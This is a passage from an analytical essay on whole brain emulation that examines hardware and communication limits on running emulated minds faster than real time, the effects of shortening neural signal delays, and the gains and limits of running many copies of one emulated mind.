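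This ceiling depends on the number of processors. With 40,000 H100s, each would update half as many neurons, the arithmetic would take less than 6 microseconds, and 10 times real time would become plausible. With 10,000, the arithmetic would take about 23 microseconds, and even 5 times real time would be impossible to reach. The cheapest version of djbinder's emulated mind is therefore also the slowest. djbinder rules out adding processors because they would raise the cost of each mind, so the limit is more economic than physical.

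The memo also describes a speed limit that money could not remove. Beyond 100 times real time, each step would last less than a microsecond, which is about how long a message takes to travel through a network and back. djbinder argues that this would leave no time for computation, however many processors ran the mind.

### Exchanging spikes less often

That second limit depends on processors exchanging spikes after every step, which simulators have avoided for years. NEST, a widely used program for simulating networks of neurons, typically updates each neuron every 0.1 milliseconds. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) explains that machines running NEST exchange spikes only once per shortest synaptic delay. If no spike can affect a neuron on another machine in less than 1 millisecond, each machine can simulate a millisecond of brain time alone before exchanging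 its spikes. Every spike still takes effect at the right moment, so the emulated mind is unchanged.

The effect on speed is easy to calculate. Let d be the shortest delay between neurons on different processors, c the clock time needed to compute one 0.1-millisecond step, and L the clock time needed for one exchange. A stretch of brain time of length d contains d/0.1 steps, with d in milliseconds, so the speed relative to real time is:

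N = d / ((d/0.1) × c + L)

Suppose c is djbinder's figure of 11 microseconds and an exchange takes 5 microseconds. The mind can run at 6.3 times real time if the processors exchange spikes at every step, and at 8.7 times if they exchange them every millisecond. Even without communication, the limit would be 9.1 times, because the arithmetic takes up most of the time. Exchanging spikes less often therefore helps djbinder's 20,000 processors only a little.

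It would help much more if engineers added enough processors to make the arithmetic very fast. The limit would then be close to d/L. If each exchange took 1 microsecond, the limit would rise from 100 to 1,000 times real time. djbinder's argument that nothing could run faster than 100 times real time therefore fails if the shortest delay between processors is longer than one step.

Measurements confirm that the delay affects speed, at least on older computers. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, a review of simulation tools, gives results for a test network running on two processors. The network ran 1.3 times slower than real time with a shortest delay of 1 millisecond, and 7.3 times slower with a shortest delay of 0.125 milliseconds.

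It is less clear whether a human brain would allow a delay of 1 millisecond. The shortest delay in two standard cortical models is 0.1 milliseconds, according to *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021). That is a single step, so NEST's method gains nothing. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, found a similar problem in a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. The average delay for messages between processes was about 76 steps, but the shortest was one. They drew their delays from normal distributions, so the shortest ones may reflect the model more than any brain.

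Their software first sends the spikes that are due immediately, without waiting for the shortest delay, then uses spare capacity to send others early. The receiving machine holds each early spike until it is due. The software also bundles spikes together. The average message was only 357 bytes, while network links usually need packets of several thousand bytes to approach full speed. This approach improved the whole program's performance by 59 to 262 per cent over standard communication methods.

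Some connections between neurons have no such delay. At a gap junction, two neurons touch and current flows directly between them, so simulating either one requires the other's voltage at every moment. *Phenomenological modeling of diverse and heterogeneous synaptic dynamics at natural density* (2022) describes a method called waveform relaxation for handling this. Two processors each simulate a whole stretch of brain time using estimates of the voltages on the other processor, exchange results, then repeat the stretch with better estimates. The processors communicate less often but do more arithmetic.

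Signals cannot travel faster than light, however engineers arrange the exchanges. Light takes a third of a microsecond to cross a machine 100 metres wide. If a signal may have to cross the whole machine within 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, the mind cannot run faster than 300 times real time. If the signal has 1 millisecond, the limit is 3,000 times. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limits are 200 and 2,000. Even with a 1-millisecond delay and no fibre, Bostrom's speed-up of 10,000 times would require a machine no more than 30 metres wide, and his speed-up of a million times, no more than 30 centimetres.

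### Measured speeds

Large simulations are still far slower than any of these limits. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports three results for Fudan University's 86-billion-neuron model. In the slowest, with neurons firing 30 times a second on average, one second of brain time took 118.8 seconds to simulate. With neurons firing 7 times a second, it took 65 seconds. The 65-second result is the better comparison for a human brain, because firing rates in the cortex are low.

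The Fudan model was also easier to run than an emulated mind would be. It used simplified neurons and coarse one-millisecond time steps, and it left out synaptic delays and learning. Even so, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes the same project, identifies the main bottleneck as memory size and the rate at which data moves through memory and between processors, rather than arithmetic.

By September 2026, Feng and colleagues had run a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as in the Fudan model, on 18,432 nodes (separate computers) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They measured how the program's speed changed with the number of nodes but did not report its speed relative to a living brain.

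They also saved memory in a way that would not work for an emulated mind. Their model's synapses are random and never change, so the computer can discard them and regenerate the same ones whenever a neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index reduced memory use to about 22 per cent of the original. An emulated person's synapses would come from a scan and change as the person learned, so the computer would have to store them.

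Simulations of small pieces of brain run much faster. Since 2014, several groups have competed to simulate the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortex, which has on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results. At first, simulating one second of brain activity took several minutes. By 2018 it took 1.8 seconds on a single GPU, and by 2023 a newer GPU ran the circuit at 3.7 times real-time speed. The record was 20 times real-time speed, on 35 boards of chips that engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. The circuit has about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

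Senk and colleagues think 100 times real time is plausible for specialised hardware, but they point out that GPUs lose time starting each routine. One leading program has to start four small routines on the GPU for every step. Each start took at least 2.5 microseconds on the machine tested, so the four together take at least 10 microseconds, which limits the simulation to about 10 times real time. djbinder's calculation doesn't include this overhead. If it applied in full to the 20,000 H100s, a step would take about 23 microseconds before any communication, and the simulation couldn't reach even 5 times real time. Engineers might avoid much of the overhead by combining the routines or by starting one while another is still running.

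The highest speeds come from neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons directly. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, gives each neuron and synapse its own analogue circuit. The circuit's voltage follows roughly the same equations as a neuron's, so the chip doesn't have to calculate the neuron's behaviour step by step, and it changes about 1,000 times faster than in a real neuron.

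At that speed, even short links add a noticeable delay in brain time. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports that a spike took between 0.9 and 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips in a four-chip system. At 1,000 times real time, this is about a millisecond of brain time, or roughly a tenth of the time a neuron's voltage typically takes to respond to input. If the delay is too long for a model, users can run the chips more slowly. A more direct link may also reduce the delay greatly. *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026) describes one that carries a spike between neighbouring units in 16 nanoseconds, though only in simulation and with a simpler router than a finished system would need.

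Each chip in these systems has only 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, so 170 trillion synapses would require about 1.3 billion chips. An analogue circuit can emulate only one neuron at a time, whereas a digital processor can update millions in turn. An earlier BrainScaleS system, built on a whole silicon wafer, reached Bostrom's figure of 10,000 times real time, but it can fit only a reduced version of the square millimetre of cortex.

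### Whether more processors keep helping

If 20,000 processors can run a mind at 5 times real time, 200,000 might run it at 50 times. Readers argued about this in the comments under "The Duplicator", an essay about a world in which people can be copied. One commenter expected each of the first emulated minds to need many processors, with many neurons on each. Adding processors would then speed up a mind almost in proportion, even if the processors themselves got no faster. A data centre might have 100,000 processors and a brain has about 100 billion neurons, so engineers could divide the work much further.

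Another commenter replied that today's hardware already splits work among enormous numbers of small units, and that communication between them is a serious bottleneck. A third commenter thought that emulating a brain might involve little arithmetic and a great deal of communication, because most neurons have many synapses and signals can travel between any two parts of the brain in a few steps.

The third commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. Running a brain in real time takes 10 units of computing and 1 unit of data transfer per second. Each machine can supply 10 units of both, so one is enough. Running the brain twice as fast takes two machines, each of which needs all the data in half the time, so the total data transfer rises to 4 units. The commenter concluded that adding machines would stop helping after a speed-up of about three.

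That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers as stated. Running at N times real time takes N machines, each of which needs N units of data per second. The example gives every machine its own 10 units of data transfer, so each reaches its limit when N is 10, or when N is 5 or 6 if sending and receiving both count towards the 10 units. The limit would be about 3.2 if all the machines read from one shared store that could supply 10 units, because together they need N² units. The general point still holds, because each new machine adds the same amount of computing but has to receive more data than the last.

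The first commenter answered that the brain is a physical object in which signals travel at only tens of metres per second. If engineers divided it into small cubes and gave each cube a processor, each processor would only have to communicate with its six neighbours. A signal between distant regions would pass from cube to cube, much as it passes through brain tissue. The third commenter hadn't thought of this and agreed that it would help a great deal, but pointed out that communication would still grow faster than computing.

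Suppose engineers cut a brain of volume V into P equal cubes. The computing for each cube is proportional to its volume, V/P, and the traffic in and out is proportional to its surface area, 6(V/P)^(2/3). The ratio of traffic to computing therefore grows as the cube root of P. It is 10 times as high with 1,000 cubes as with one, and 100 times as high with a million.

This penalty is much smaller than the one in the toy example, and adding processors still always makes the mind faster. While computing is the bottleneck, eight times as many processors make the mind eight times faster. Once the links between cubes are full, eight times as many processors make it only four times faster, because speed then grows as P^(2/3).

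Passing signals from cube to cube also takes time. With 20,000 cubes, there are about 27 in a row from one side of the brain to the other. In the brain itself, a signal travelling 15 centimetres at 50 metres per second takes 3 milliseconds. If each processor takes about a microsecond to pass the signal on, close to the time Feng and colleagues give for one hop on LineShine, the signal takes 27 microseconds to cross the machine. The mind could then run at no more than about 110 times real time. Most large computers have switches that connect distant processors in fewer hops, so they could run the mind faster, but they would need many more long cables.

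The brain's wiring seems to fall between the two commenters' descriptions. Lu and colleagues used brain imaging to estimate which of thousands of small regions connect to one another, and found connections between only 0.72 per cent of possible pairs. Feng and colleagues' simulation ran as about 295,000 processes, each having to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average. That is far more than six neighbours, but only about 6 per cent of the total.

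Software does not always take advantage of this. NEST assigns neurons to its processes in rotation. According to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), this balances the work best if the network is uniform. But it puts neighbouring neurons on different machines, so signals that would have stayed inside one of the commenter's cubes have to travel between machines. Lu and colleagues instead placed neurons according to their connections, which cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to about half.

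Feng and colleagues' scaling tests are the best evidence so far on how long near-linear gains last. Quadrupling the nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 made the whole-brain model run about 3.8 times faster, which supports the first commenter. A model half the size ran about 3.7 times faster when the nodes increased from 2,304 to 9,216. But doubling the nodes again, to 18,432, increased its speed by only about another 50 per cent, because the processors no longer had enough computing to do while they waited for messages.

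Better software can postpone this point. Between two recent versions of NEST, programmers cut the simulation time for the square millimetre of cortex by 60 per cent, mainly by collecting and delivering spikes more efficiently. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) reports that sending spikes between machines then took up a larger share of the time as the number of machines grew.

Waiting for better hardware helps less than one would expect from the usual figures for computing progress. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between processors 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that comes to about 240 times the processing speed, but only 10 times the memory bandwidth and 5 times the bandwidth between processors. An emulated mind that spends most of its time waiting for data would speed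 up at the slower rates.

### Waiting for the outside world

A fast mind also has to deal with a world that still runs at normal speed. Bostrom describes a mind that runs at 10,000 times human speed and watches a friend drop a teacup. The cup takes several hours of subjective time to reach the carpet, long enough for the mind to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

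Suppose an emulated neuroscientist has a project that would take ten months at human speed: two months for neurons to grow in a dish, and eight months of planning, analysis and writing. At 5 times real time, the eight months shrink to about seven weeks, but the neurons still take two months, so the project takes 3.6 months. At 10,000 times real time, the project still takes slightly more than two months, and the neurons' growth would seem to her to last more than 1,600 years. Making her 2,000 times faster therefore makes the project less than twice as fast.

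Mathematics and programming are less affected because most of the work can happen inside the computer, though a fast mind still has to wait for any ordinary software it uses, which runs no faster than before. Conversation with people involves worse delays. A mind running at 10,000 times real time would wait a subjective week for a human colleague who takes a minute to reply. Another emulated mind could reply at the same speed, but if it were on the other side of the Earth, a message through 20,000 kilometres of optical fibre would take a tenth of a second to arrive, or about 17 minutes of subjective time.

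An emulated mind on a digital computer wouldn't have to experience these waits. Its operators could save its state, stop the program and restart it when the answer arrived. Other minds could use the processors in the meantime. The analogue circuits in BrainScaleS-2 cannot stop partway through a run, so a mind on similar hardware would have to live through the week.

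## Shortening signal delays inside the emulated brain

Giving an emulated mind "faster interconnects" can mean speeding up the links between processors or shortening the conduction delays between emulated neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues mean the links between processors when they list interconnect bandwidth among the main bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. Speeding up these links affects only how fast the mind runs. Shortening the conduction delays, while each neuron takes as long as before to respond to its input, changes the rule f and therefore the way the mind works.

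Shortening signal delays alone is easy to confuse with speeding up the whole emulation, because the gap between nerve and circuit signal speeds makes both look attractive. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson notes that human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. He also asks how quickly a computer could work out when each neuron should fire, since real neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, so he is describing a mind in which signals and neurons both speed up.

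Shortening only the delays is easy, but it is hard to know what the change would do to the person. In a typical simulation, a conduction delay is a stored number that sets how long the program holds a spike before delivering it. A programmer could halve every delay in an emulated brain with one line of code and no new hardware. The mind might even run more slowly afterwards, because the processors would have to exchange spikes more often.

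### A feedback loop with a delay

Suppose one group of neurons excites a second group, which inhibits the first in return. Let x be the amount by which the first group's activity differs from its normal level. A simple equation for the loop is:

τ dx/dt = −x(t) − g x(t−d)

The time constant τ measures how slowly the neurons respond. The first term on the right brings activity back to normal even without feedback. The second term is the other group's correction, which has strength g and depends on the activity d milliseconds ago.

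Someone using a shower with long pipes has a similar problem. The temperature she feels depends on where the tap was several seconds earlier, so she turns it too far one way and then the other. She can stop the swings by making smaller adjustments, which lowers g, or by shortening the pipe, which lowers d.

If we measure time in units of τ, the equation depends on only two numbers, g and the ratio d/τ. Running an emulation at 5 times real time divides both d and τ by five in wall-clock time, so the ratio and the behaviour stay the same, whereas shortening only the delay d changes the ratio.

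Nelson and Crofts (2026), in *Exploring Neural Dynamics with Time Delays*, show how to find the delay at which such a system starts to oscillate. They look for solutions proportional to e^(λt), which die away if the real part of λ is negative and grow if it is positive. At the boundary, λ = iω, where ω is the frequency of the oscillation. For the loop above, this gives ωτ = √(g²−1) and cos(ωd) = −1/g. The first condition requires g to be greater than 1, so a loop with weaker feedback never starts to oscillate, however long the delay. Together they give the critical delay:

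d_c = τ arccos(−1/g) / √(g²−1)

With g = 2 and τ = 10 milliseconds, the critical delay is about 12 milliseconds. If the actual delay is 16 milliseconds, a small disturbance grows by about 40 per cent per cycle. In the equation, this growth never stops, but real neurons have a maximum firing rate, so the loop would settle into a steady rhythm of about 22 cycles per second. If an engineer cuts the delay to 8 milliseconds, each cycle is half the size of the one before, and the rhythm soon disappears.

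The effect of shortening a delay depends on its initial length. Cutting it from 16 to 13 milliseconds preserves the rhythm, but cutting it from 12.5 to 11.5 crosses a threshold and eliminates it. The rhythm may already be weak just above that threshold, but a small change in delay can still determine whether it exists.

The same mathematics applies beyond neurons. In *Stochastic switching of delayed feedback suppresses oscillations in genetic regulatory systems*, Karamched and Miles (2023) model a protein that slows its own production after a delay. In their units, the critical delay is about 0.9, so the protein's concentration settles with a delay of 0.6 and oscillates with a delay of 1.2. When the delay switches rapidly and at random between two values, the concentration can become steady even if each value alone would cause oscillations.

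A brain has a huge number of overlapping loops, so the equation can't predict what halving the brain's delays would do. In a model of two connected neurons, *Distributed delays stabilize neural feedback systems* (2007) found that the critical average delay rises as the delays become more varied. Halving every delay would also halve the spread between them, which might remove some of this steadying effect. Connection strengths matter too. *Stability of coupled Wilson-Cowan systems with distributed delays* (2023) models loops between the cortex and the basal ganglia, deep structures that help control movement. Strengthening one feedback connection in that model started an oscillation, and strengthening it further stopped the oscillation.

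### How brains tune their delays

Whether shorter delays would help depends partly on why the brain has them. If they exist only because the brain is built from slow materials, an engineer might remove them safely. But if the brain has adjusted the delays to one another, removing them could put its signals out of sync.

Limited space explains at least some of the slowness. Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, studied 17 patients who already had electrodes in their brains for clinical monitoring. They stimulated one area, recorded the response in another, and used MRI to estimate the length of the path between them. In the four large bundles of fibres they measured, most connections were slow and a few were very fast. The speed of a fibre insulated with myelin, a fatty coating, rises roughly in proportion to its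 diameter. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the cross-section, which is hard to fit in a skull but would not be a constraint in an emulation.

But brains also adjust their delays. *A computational roadmap to activity-dependent myelination* (Nguyen and Lefebvre, 2026) reviews evidence that myelin-producing cells respond to the activity of nearby neurons, in adults as well as children. These cells can add or remove myelin and change the length of the gaps in it, usually over hours to days. In one model based on measurements from rats, changing these gaps by micrometres raised the speed of signals in the optic nerve by up to 20 per cent.

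Learning does not always make connections faster. *Forelimb Motor Learning and Memory Consolidation Drives Distinct Oligodendrocyte Plasticity* reports that mice that learned to reach for food produced fewer new myelin-forming cells in part of the motor cortex, and that the gaps in their myelin grew longer. Longer gaps often slow signals, though the effect depends on how many ion channels the gaps contain.

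Experiments that block new myelin suggest these changes matter. *Myelin dysfunction in aging and brain disorders* describes mice that could not form new myelin after learning to fear a particular place. The mice remembered the place normally at first but had trouble recalling it weeks later. According to *Axonal neurotransmitter release in the regulation of myelination*, sound thickened the myelin on active nerve fibres, while earplugs prevented this and impaired the processing of sound timing. Altered delays may not fully explain these results, because myelin also helps supply nerve fibres with energy and earplugs affect more than myelin.

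Delays also affect learning. Under a spike-timing rule, a synapse strengthens if a spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives shortly after. Suppose neuron A's spike takes 8 milliseconds to reach neuron B, and other inputs make B fire 5 milliseconds after A. The spike arrives 3 milliseconds too late, and the synapse weakens. If an engineer cuts the delay to 4 milliseconds, the spike arrives 1 millisecond before B fires, and the synapse strengthens instead.

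Timing also matters between regions. Many brain regions have rhythms of activity, and neuroscientists think regions communicate better when their rhythms stay in step. Nguyen and Lefebvre describe simulations in which changing delays by milliseconds made it harder for groups of neurons to synchronise. These simulations represent a whole region as a single oscillator, so they are better evidence that delays can matter than of how large the effect is in a person.

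### Evidence from people

If shorter delays improved thinking, we might expect people with faster white matter, the tissue that contains the brain's long-distance fibres, to think better. *Composite reaction time and variability correlate with whole-brain white-matter characteristics* (Messaritaki, Hedge and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a link in 159 healthy adults, using an analysis plan registered in advance. Each person did three tasks that required a quick choice, such as deciding whether a picture showed a face or a scene. People whose brain scans indicated more efficient networks of connections responded slightly faster and more consistently. Network efficiency had a correlation of −0.18 with average reaction time and −0.21 with its variability, so it accounted for only about 3 to 4 per cent of the differences between people in either measure.

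Even this small link is uncertain. None of the results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the link with average reaction time was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for age. They found no link with accuracy, and none when they weighted the connections by an estimate of myelin, which should be more closely related to conduction speed.

Links between white matter and cognition are easier to find in older or ill people. *Understanding Cognitive Aging Through White Matter* reports that people with less dense fibres in areas affected by ageing had slower processing and poorer control of attention. *Silent yet impaired* reports that, in people with white-matter damage but no symptoms, healthier tracts went with faster and more accurate memory for faces. Its statistical analysis suggested that brain rhythms partly explained the link between some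 tracts and general cognition. However, *A comparison of white matter microstructure and correlates with neuropsychological measures* found no link in either younger or older adults between a common measure of white-matter structure and executive function, which includes planning and switching between tasks.

All of this human evidence is correlational. Ageing and disease could damage white matter and impair thinking separately, and most of these scans measure the structure of fibres rather than how fast they carry signals. Damage can block or weaken signals as well as delay them. Even if repairing a damaged connection restored someone's memory, doubling the speed of a healthy one might not help.

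### What shorter delays might improve

The best argument for shortening delays is that distant parts of a brain could work together more closely. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* quotes Bostrom's calculation of how large a system can be if a signal must travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. The maximum width is about 60 centimetres at 120 metres per second, the fastest speed for nerve fibres, and about 1,000 kilometres for an electronic system.

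A human brain fits easily within the 60 centimetres, but most of its fibres are much slower than Bostrom's figure of 120 metres per second. A round trip of 15 centimetres each way takes 2.5 milliseconds at that speed and 30 milliseconds at 10 metres per second. With shorter delays, two regions could compare partial results more often before a decision was due, which might improve the decision.

Larger brains would gain more from shorter delays. A brain with eight times the volume is twice as wide, so signals take twice as long to cross it if the fibres are no faster. In an emulation, engineers could add tissue without lengthening the signal delays between existing regions.

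Shortening signal delays would make the emulation only modestly faster. Suppose a decision passes through ten stages, and at each stage the neurons take 20 milliseconds to respond and the signal takes 5 milliseconds to reach the next. The decision takes 250 milliseconds. Removing the conduction delays would reduce this to 200, while running the same mind at 5 times real time would reduce it to 50 without changing how it thinks. Shortening delays is therefore worth the risk only if it improves the quality of thought.

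Some encouraging evidence comes from mice. Jeffries (2016), in *ERK1/2 Activation in Preexisting Oligodendrocytes of Adult Mice Drives New Myelin Synthesis*, switched on a chemical pathway in the myelin-forming cells of adult mice. *White matter structure and myelin-related gene expression alterations with experience* summarises the effects of this kind of change as thicker myelin throughout the brain, faster nerve conduction and altered behaviour. Jeffries describes the result as enhanced function. So an adult brain can apparently tolerate a general increase in conduction speed, and may benefit from one. But the increase was limited to what thicker myelin can provide, and a mouse's better performance on a test doesn't show that a person would reason better.

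### What shorter delays might break

Shortening every signal delay by the same proportion would still disturb the brain's timing. Suppose two signals reach a neuron by different routes, one taking 20 milliseconds and the other 12. If the first sets out 8 milliseconds earlier, they arrive together and can make the neuron fire. If an engineer halves both delays, the signals arrive 4 milliseconds apart, and the neuron may not fire.

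Too much synchrony can be as harmful as too little. *Maladaptive myelination promotes generalized epilepsy progression* (Knowles, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied rats and mice with absence seizures, in which the animal briefly stops moving while large parts of its brain fire in rhythm. After the seizures began, myelin thickened in the affected network. The researchers then bred seizure-prone mice whose myelin could not respond to the seizures. These mice had 51 per cent fewer seizures per hour at four months than mice with normal myelin plasticity, and 70 per cent fewer at six months. During their seizures, activity on the two sides of the brain was also less synchronised.

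Each group had only four to six mice, but a drug that blocked new myelin-forming cells also reduced seizures, by about 35 per cent. Knowles and colleagues conclude that "more myelin is not necessarily better". They did not measure conduction delays, so it is an inference that faster signals contributed to the seizures. The mice were also already prone to epilepsy, and a healthy brain might have coped.

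If faster signals did contribute, they had the opposite effect from the one in the simple loop, where a shorter delay removed an oscillation. Halving the delays in an emulated brain might therefore weaken a rhythm that the person needed for memory, strengthen one that caused seizures, or do both in different places. This could happen even if the scan and the functional model were accurate. Predicting the effect of new delays requires some of the functional understanding that Sandberg and Bostrom think is mostly unnecessary for copying a brain.

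### Whether the brain could retune itself

Engineers might avoid these problems by shortening the delays slowly and letting plasticity adjust everything else. Brains already adapt to gradual changes in timing. Myelin grows throughout childhood and continues to change in adults, yet people don't have to relearn how to walk.

Nguyen and Lefebvre describe a simulation that supports this idea. Removing some of the connections in a simulated network of brain regions disrupted the synchrony between regions, but the network recovered when conduction speeds could adjust to activity. The model used a simple invented rule for these adjustments because nobody knows the biological one. It also compressed changes that take hours or days into a much shorter time.

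The feedback loop shows why recovery might be incomplete. After an engineer cuts the delay from 16 to 8 milliseconds, synapses could restore the lost rhythm by raising the feedback strength, g, from 2 to just over 2.6, but the rhythm would then run at about 39 cycles per second instead of 22. Any region that had learned to work with the old rhythm would also have to adjust, and so would the regions connected to it.

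Plasticity might also undo the upgrade. If the emulation included the biological rules for myelin, those rules might lengthen the delays again once the timing was disturbed. Engineers could switch them off and let only the synapses adapt, but then the mind would lose one of its normal ways of learning. Even if the brain regained its stability, it would not necessarily think better than before.

None of this has been tested, because no emulated mind exists. With one, engineers could shorten its delays by 1 per cent per subjective week and watch for seizures, memory problems or changes in personality. Halving the delays would take 69 subjective weeks, or about 14 calendar weeks at 5 times real time. An unaltered copy would have to live through the same 69 weeks for comparison.

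## More copies and groups of linked copies

Copying an emulated mind doesn't change how it works or require new knowledge of brains, unlike shortening its signal delays. An engineer loads the saved state onto another set of processors and starts the program, and the new mind has all the skills and memories of the first. Each copy needs only more hardware, though it may need a lot. At djbinder's central estimate of 20,000 H100s per mind, a thousand minds would need 20 million.

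Skilled adults take much longer to produce than machines, and Hanson (2012) argues in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that this greatly limits economic growth today. A copy of an emulated lawyer or plumber, however, could start work the same day.

### Training once and copying afterwards

Suppose it takes ten subjective years to train an emulated surgeon. If her employer makes a thousand copies on the day she qualifies, the training comes to less than four days of computing per copy. Employers could then afford to spend a lot on training and on choosing whom to train. Hanson imagines that a few hundred people, out of the seven billion then alive, might supply most of the emulated workforce.

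Small differences in ability would greatly affect how many copies of each worker exist. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes a worker who is 0.1% more effective than the runner-up and allows unlimited copying. Every employer in the profession might choose him, which could give him millions of times as many copies as his rival. But the work would be only 0.1% better than if they had all chosen the rival.

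Copies can also be temporary. Hanson describes a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers always working two hours a day, although the copies together do 2,000 hours of plumbing daily. A software developer could design the main parts of a large program, split into one copy per part, and keep splitting until the pieces were small. One copy would remain at each level to test how the pieces fit together.

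Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that copying could improve the quality of work as well as the amount. People do worse when they are tired, distracted or bored. An employer could save a worker's state regularly and start a fresh copy from her best saved state for every short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for jobs under about an hour. He compares the gain to a one-time multiplier, since no copy would work better than the original did at her peak. For a longer job, the employer could save her state again after she had read the background material.

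### Dividing a project among copies

More copies finish a project sooner only if they can work on it at the same time. Amdahl (1967) made this point about computers, when many engineers expected large gains from connecting several processors. He estimated that 40 per cent of the instructions in working programs were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. Even if engineers cut this share by half or slightly more, he thought, it would limit the total speedup to a factor of five to seven.

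If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence, N copies finish a project of fixed size sooner by a factor of:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a project would take one emulated mathematician ten months, including one month of steps that each depend on the one before. Dividing the other nine months of work among 1,000 copies would cut that part to about six and a half hours, but the sequential steps would still take a month. The copies would finish about 9.9 times sooner than she would alone, and adding more copies could never raise that to 10. Running her at 5 times real time would shorten every part, so she would finish alone in two months. A thousand copies at that speed would need about six days.

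Ten copies at ordinary speed would finish 5.3 times sooner, so the other 990 add less than the first ten. The maximum speedup is higher if less of the work is sequential. For example, a program that is 99 per cent parallel can run at most 100 times faster, even on a million processors (Dive into Systems, *Parallel Performance Basics*).

This limit applies to how long a given project takes, so copies are better suited to proving many separate theorems than to proving one theorem much sooner. An employer with a thousand copies might therefore choose a bigger project. If the sequential part still took a month, the copies could spend the other nine months on separate pieces and do about 900 times as much work as one mathematician could in the same ten months.

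AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, give some idea of how much the type of work matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups, each with the same amount of computing. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a centrally coordinated team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

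Those teams had to divide a fixed amount of computing among their members, whereas each new emulated mind would run on its own added hardware. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports an experiment closer to that situation. With one OpenAI model, increasing the number of agents from 10 to 20 raised the number of completed tasks from about 103 to 187 and the number of messages per task from 4.4 to 5.9.

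Hanson suggests running managers faster to reduce the work of coordination. In a company of 341 people where every manager has four direct subordinates, the top three levels contain 21 managers. One person running 21 times faster could replace them all, which would eliminate the meetings among them. At 5 times real time, djbinder's approximate limit, one person could replace only the top five managers.

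### A thousand brains in a box

J. Storrs Hall, who writes about nanotechnology and AI, thought that copies could take emulation beyond human intelligence. In Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, he replied to Chalmers's talk at the 2009 summit by proposing a box of a thousand emulated brains, run as fast as possible and given all the communication links they need. They could try different ways of organising themselves, have children and teach them. Hall asked how anyone could argue that such a box was not a superintelligence. He considered human societies superintelligent already, and pointed to the scientific community, whose knowledge and abilities had grown exponentially over 500 years.

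Hall's box combines speed, numbers and good communication. Chalmers does not count greater speed as greater intelligence, so the hardware's speed cannot support Hall's case against him. At ordinary speed, the box is roughly a large research institute, which certainly produces more than any of its members could. We could test whether it is also more intelligent by asking whether it solves problems that its ablest member could not solve alone, even with as much subjective time as the whole group had used.

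In some cases, a group of copies would achieve more than one copy working for the same total time. A thousand specialists can know more between them than one person can learn, and one person might not be able to keep working for a thousand years. Hanson speculated in 1994 that emulated minds might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. A group is also more likely to have a lucky idea. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of seeing how to prove a theorem, at least one of a thousand copies is almost certain to find the proof. But extra copies don't help if the original could never have had the necessary idea.

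Hanson had argued that human abilities were already growing and would reach superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied in 2012 that economic and cultural development might increase "community intelligence", but he saw little reason to expect a gain within centuries as large as the one from mouse to human. The scientific community that Hall admires had far more than a thousand members and took 500 years to achieve what it did, so a box of a thousand minds would need great speed or many more members to match it.

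Chalmers's definition of AI+ leaves open whether a group can count as one system. If it can, a good university may already qualify, and Hall accepts something like this when he writes that people have "in a sense" already built superintelligent machines. If only individual minds count, the box contains a thousand minds of ordinary human intelligence. Either way, Hall has shown that copies could achieve far more than one person, but he has not shown that any single copy would think better.

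Hanson seems less concerned about the difference. Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reports that when he was asked online whether human intellect would still limit scientific progress, he said ems would eventually find ways to make their brains smarter, but he wasn't sure it would make much difference.

### Shared blind spots

Unlike the members of a human society, a thousand copies of one mathematician would begin with the same education, habits and mistakes. If she tends to overlook a certain kind of gap in a proof, her copies probably will too.

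*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, includes a formula that shows how shared errors limit a group. Suppose N copies each estimate the same quantity. Each copy's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two copies' errors is ρ. The variance of the group's average error is:

Var = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Averaging the estimates of more copies reduces the error from their independent mistakes, but not from the mistakes they share. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, averaging the estimates of a thousand copies is only about as accurate as averaging those of five people whose errors are independent. If it is 0.5, the average is only about as accurate as that of two such people. Nobody knows what the correlation would be for copies of a person, though it would probably fall as their experiences diverged.

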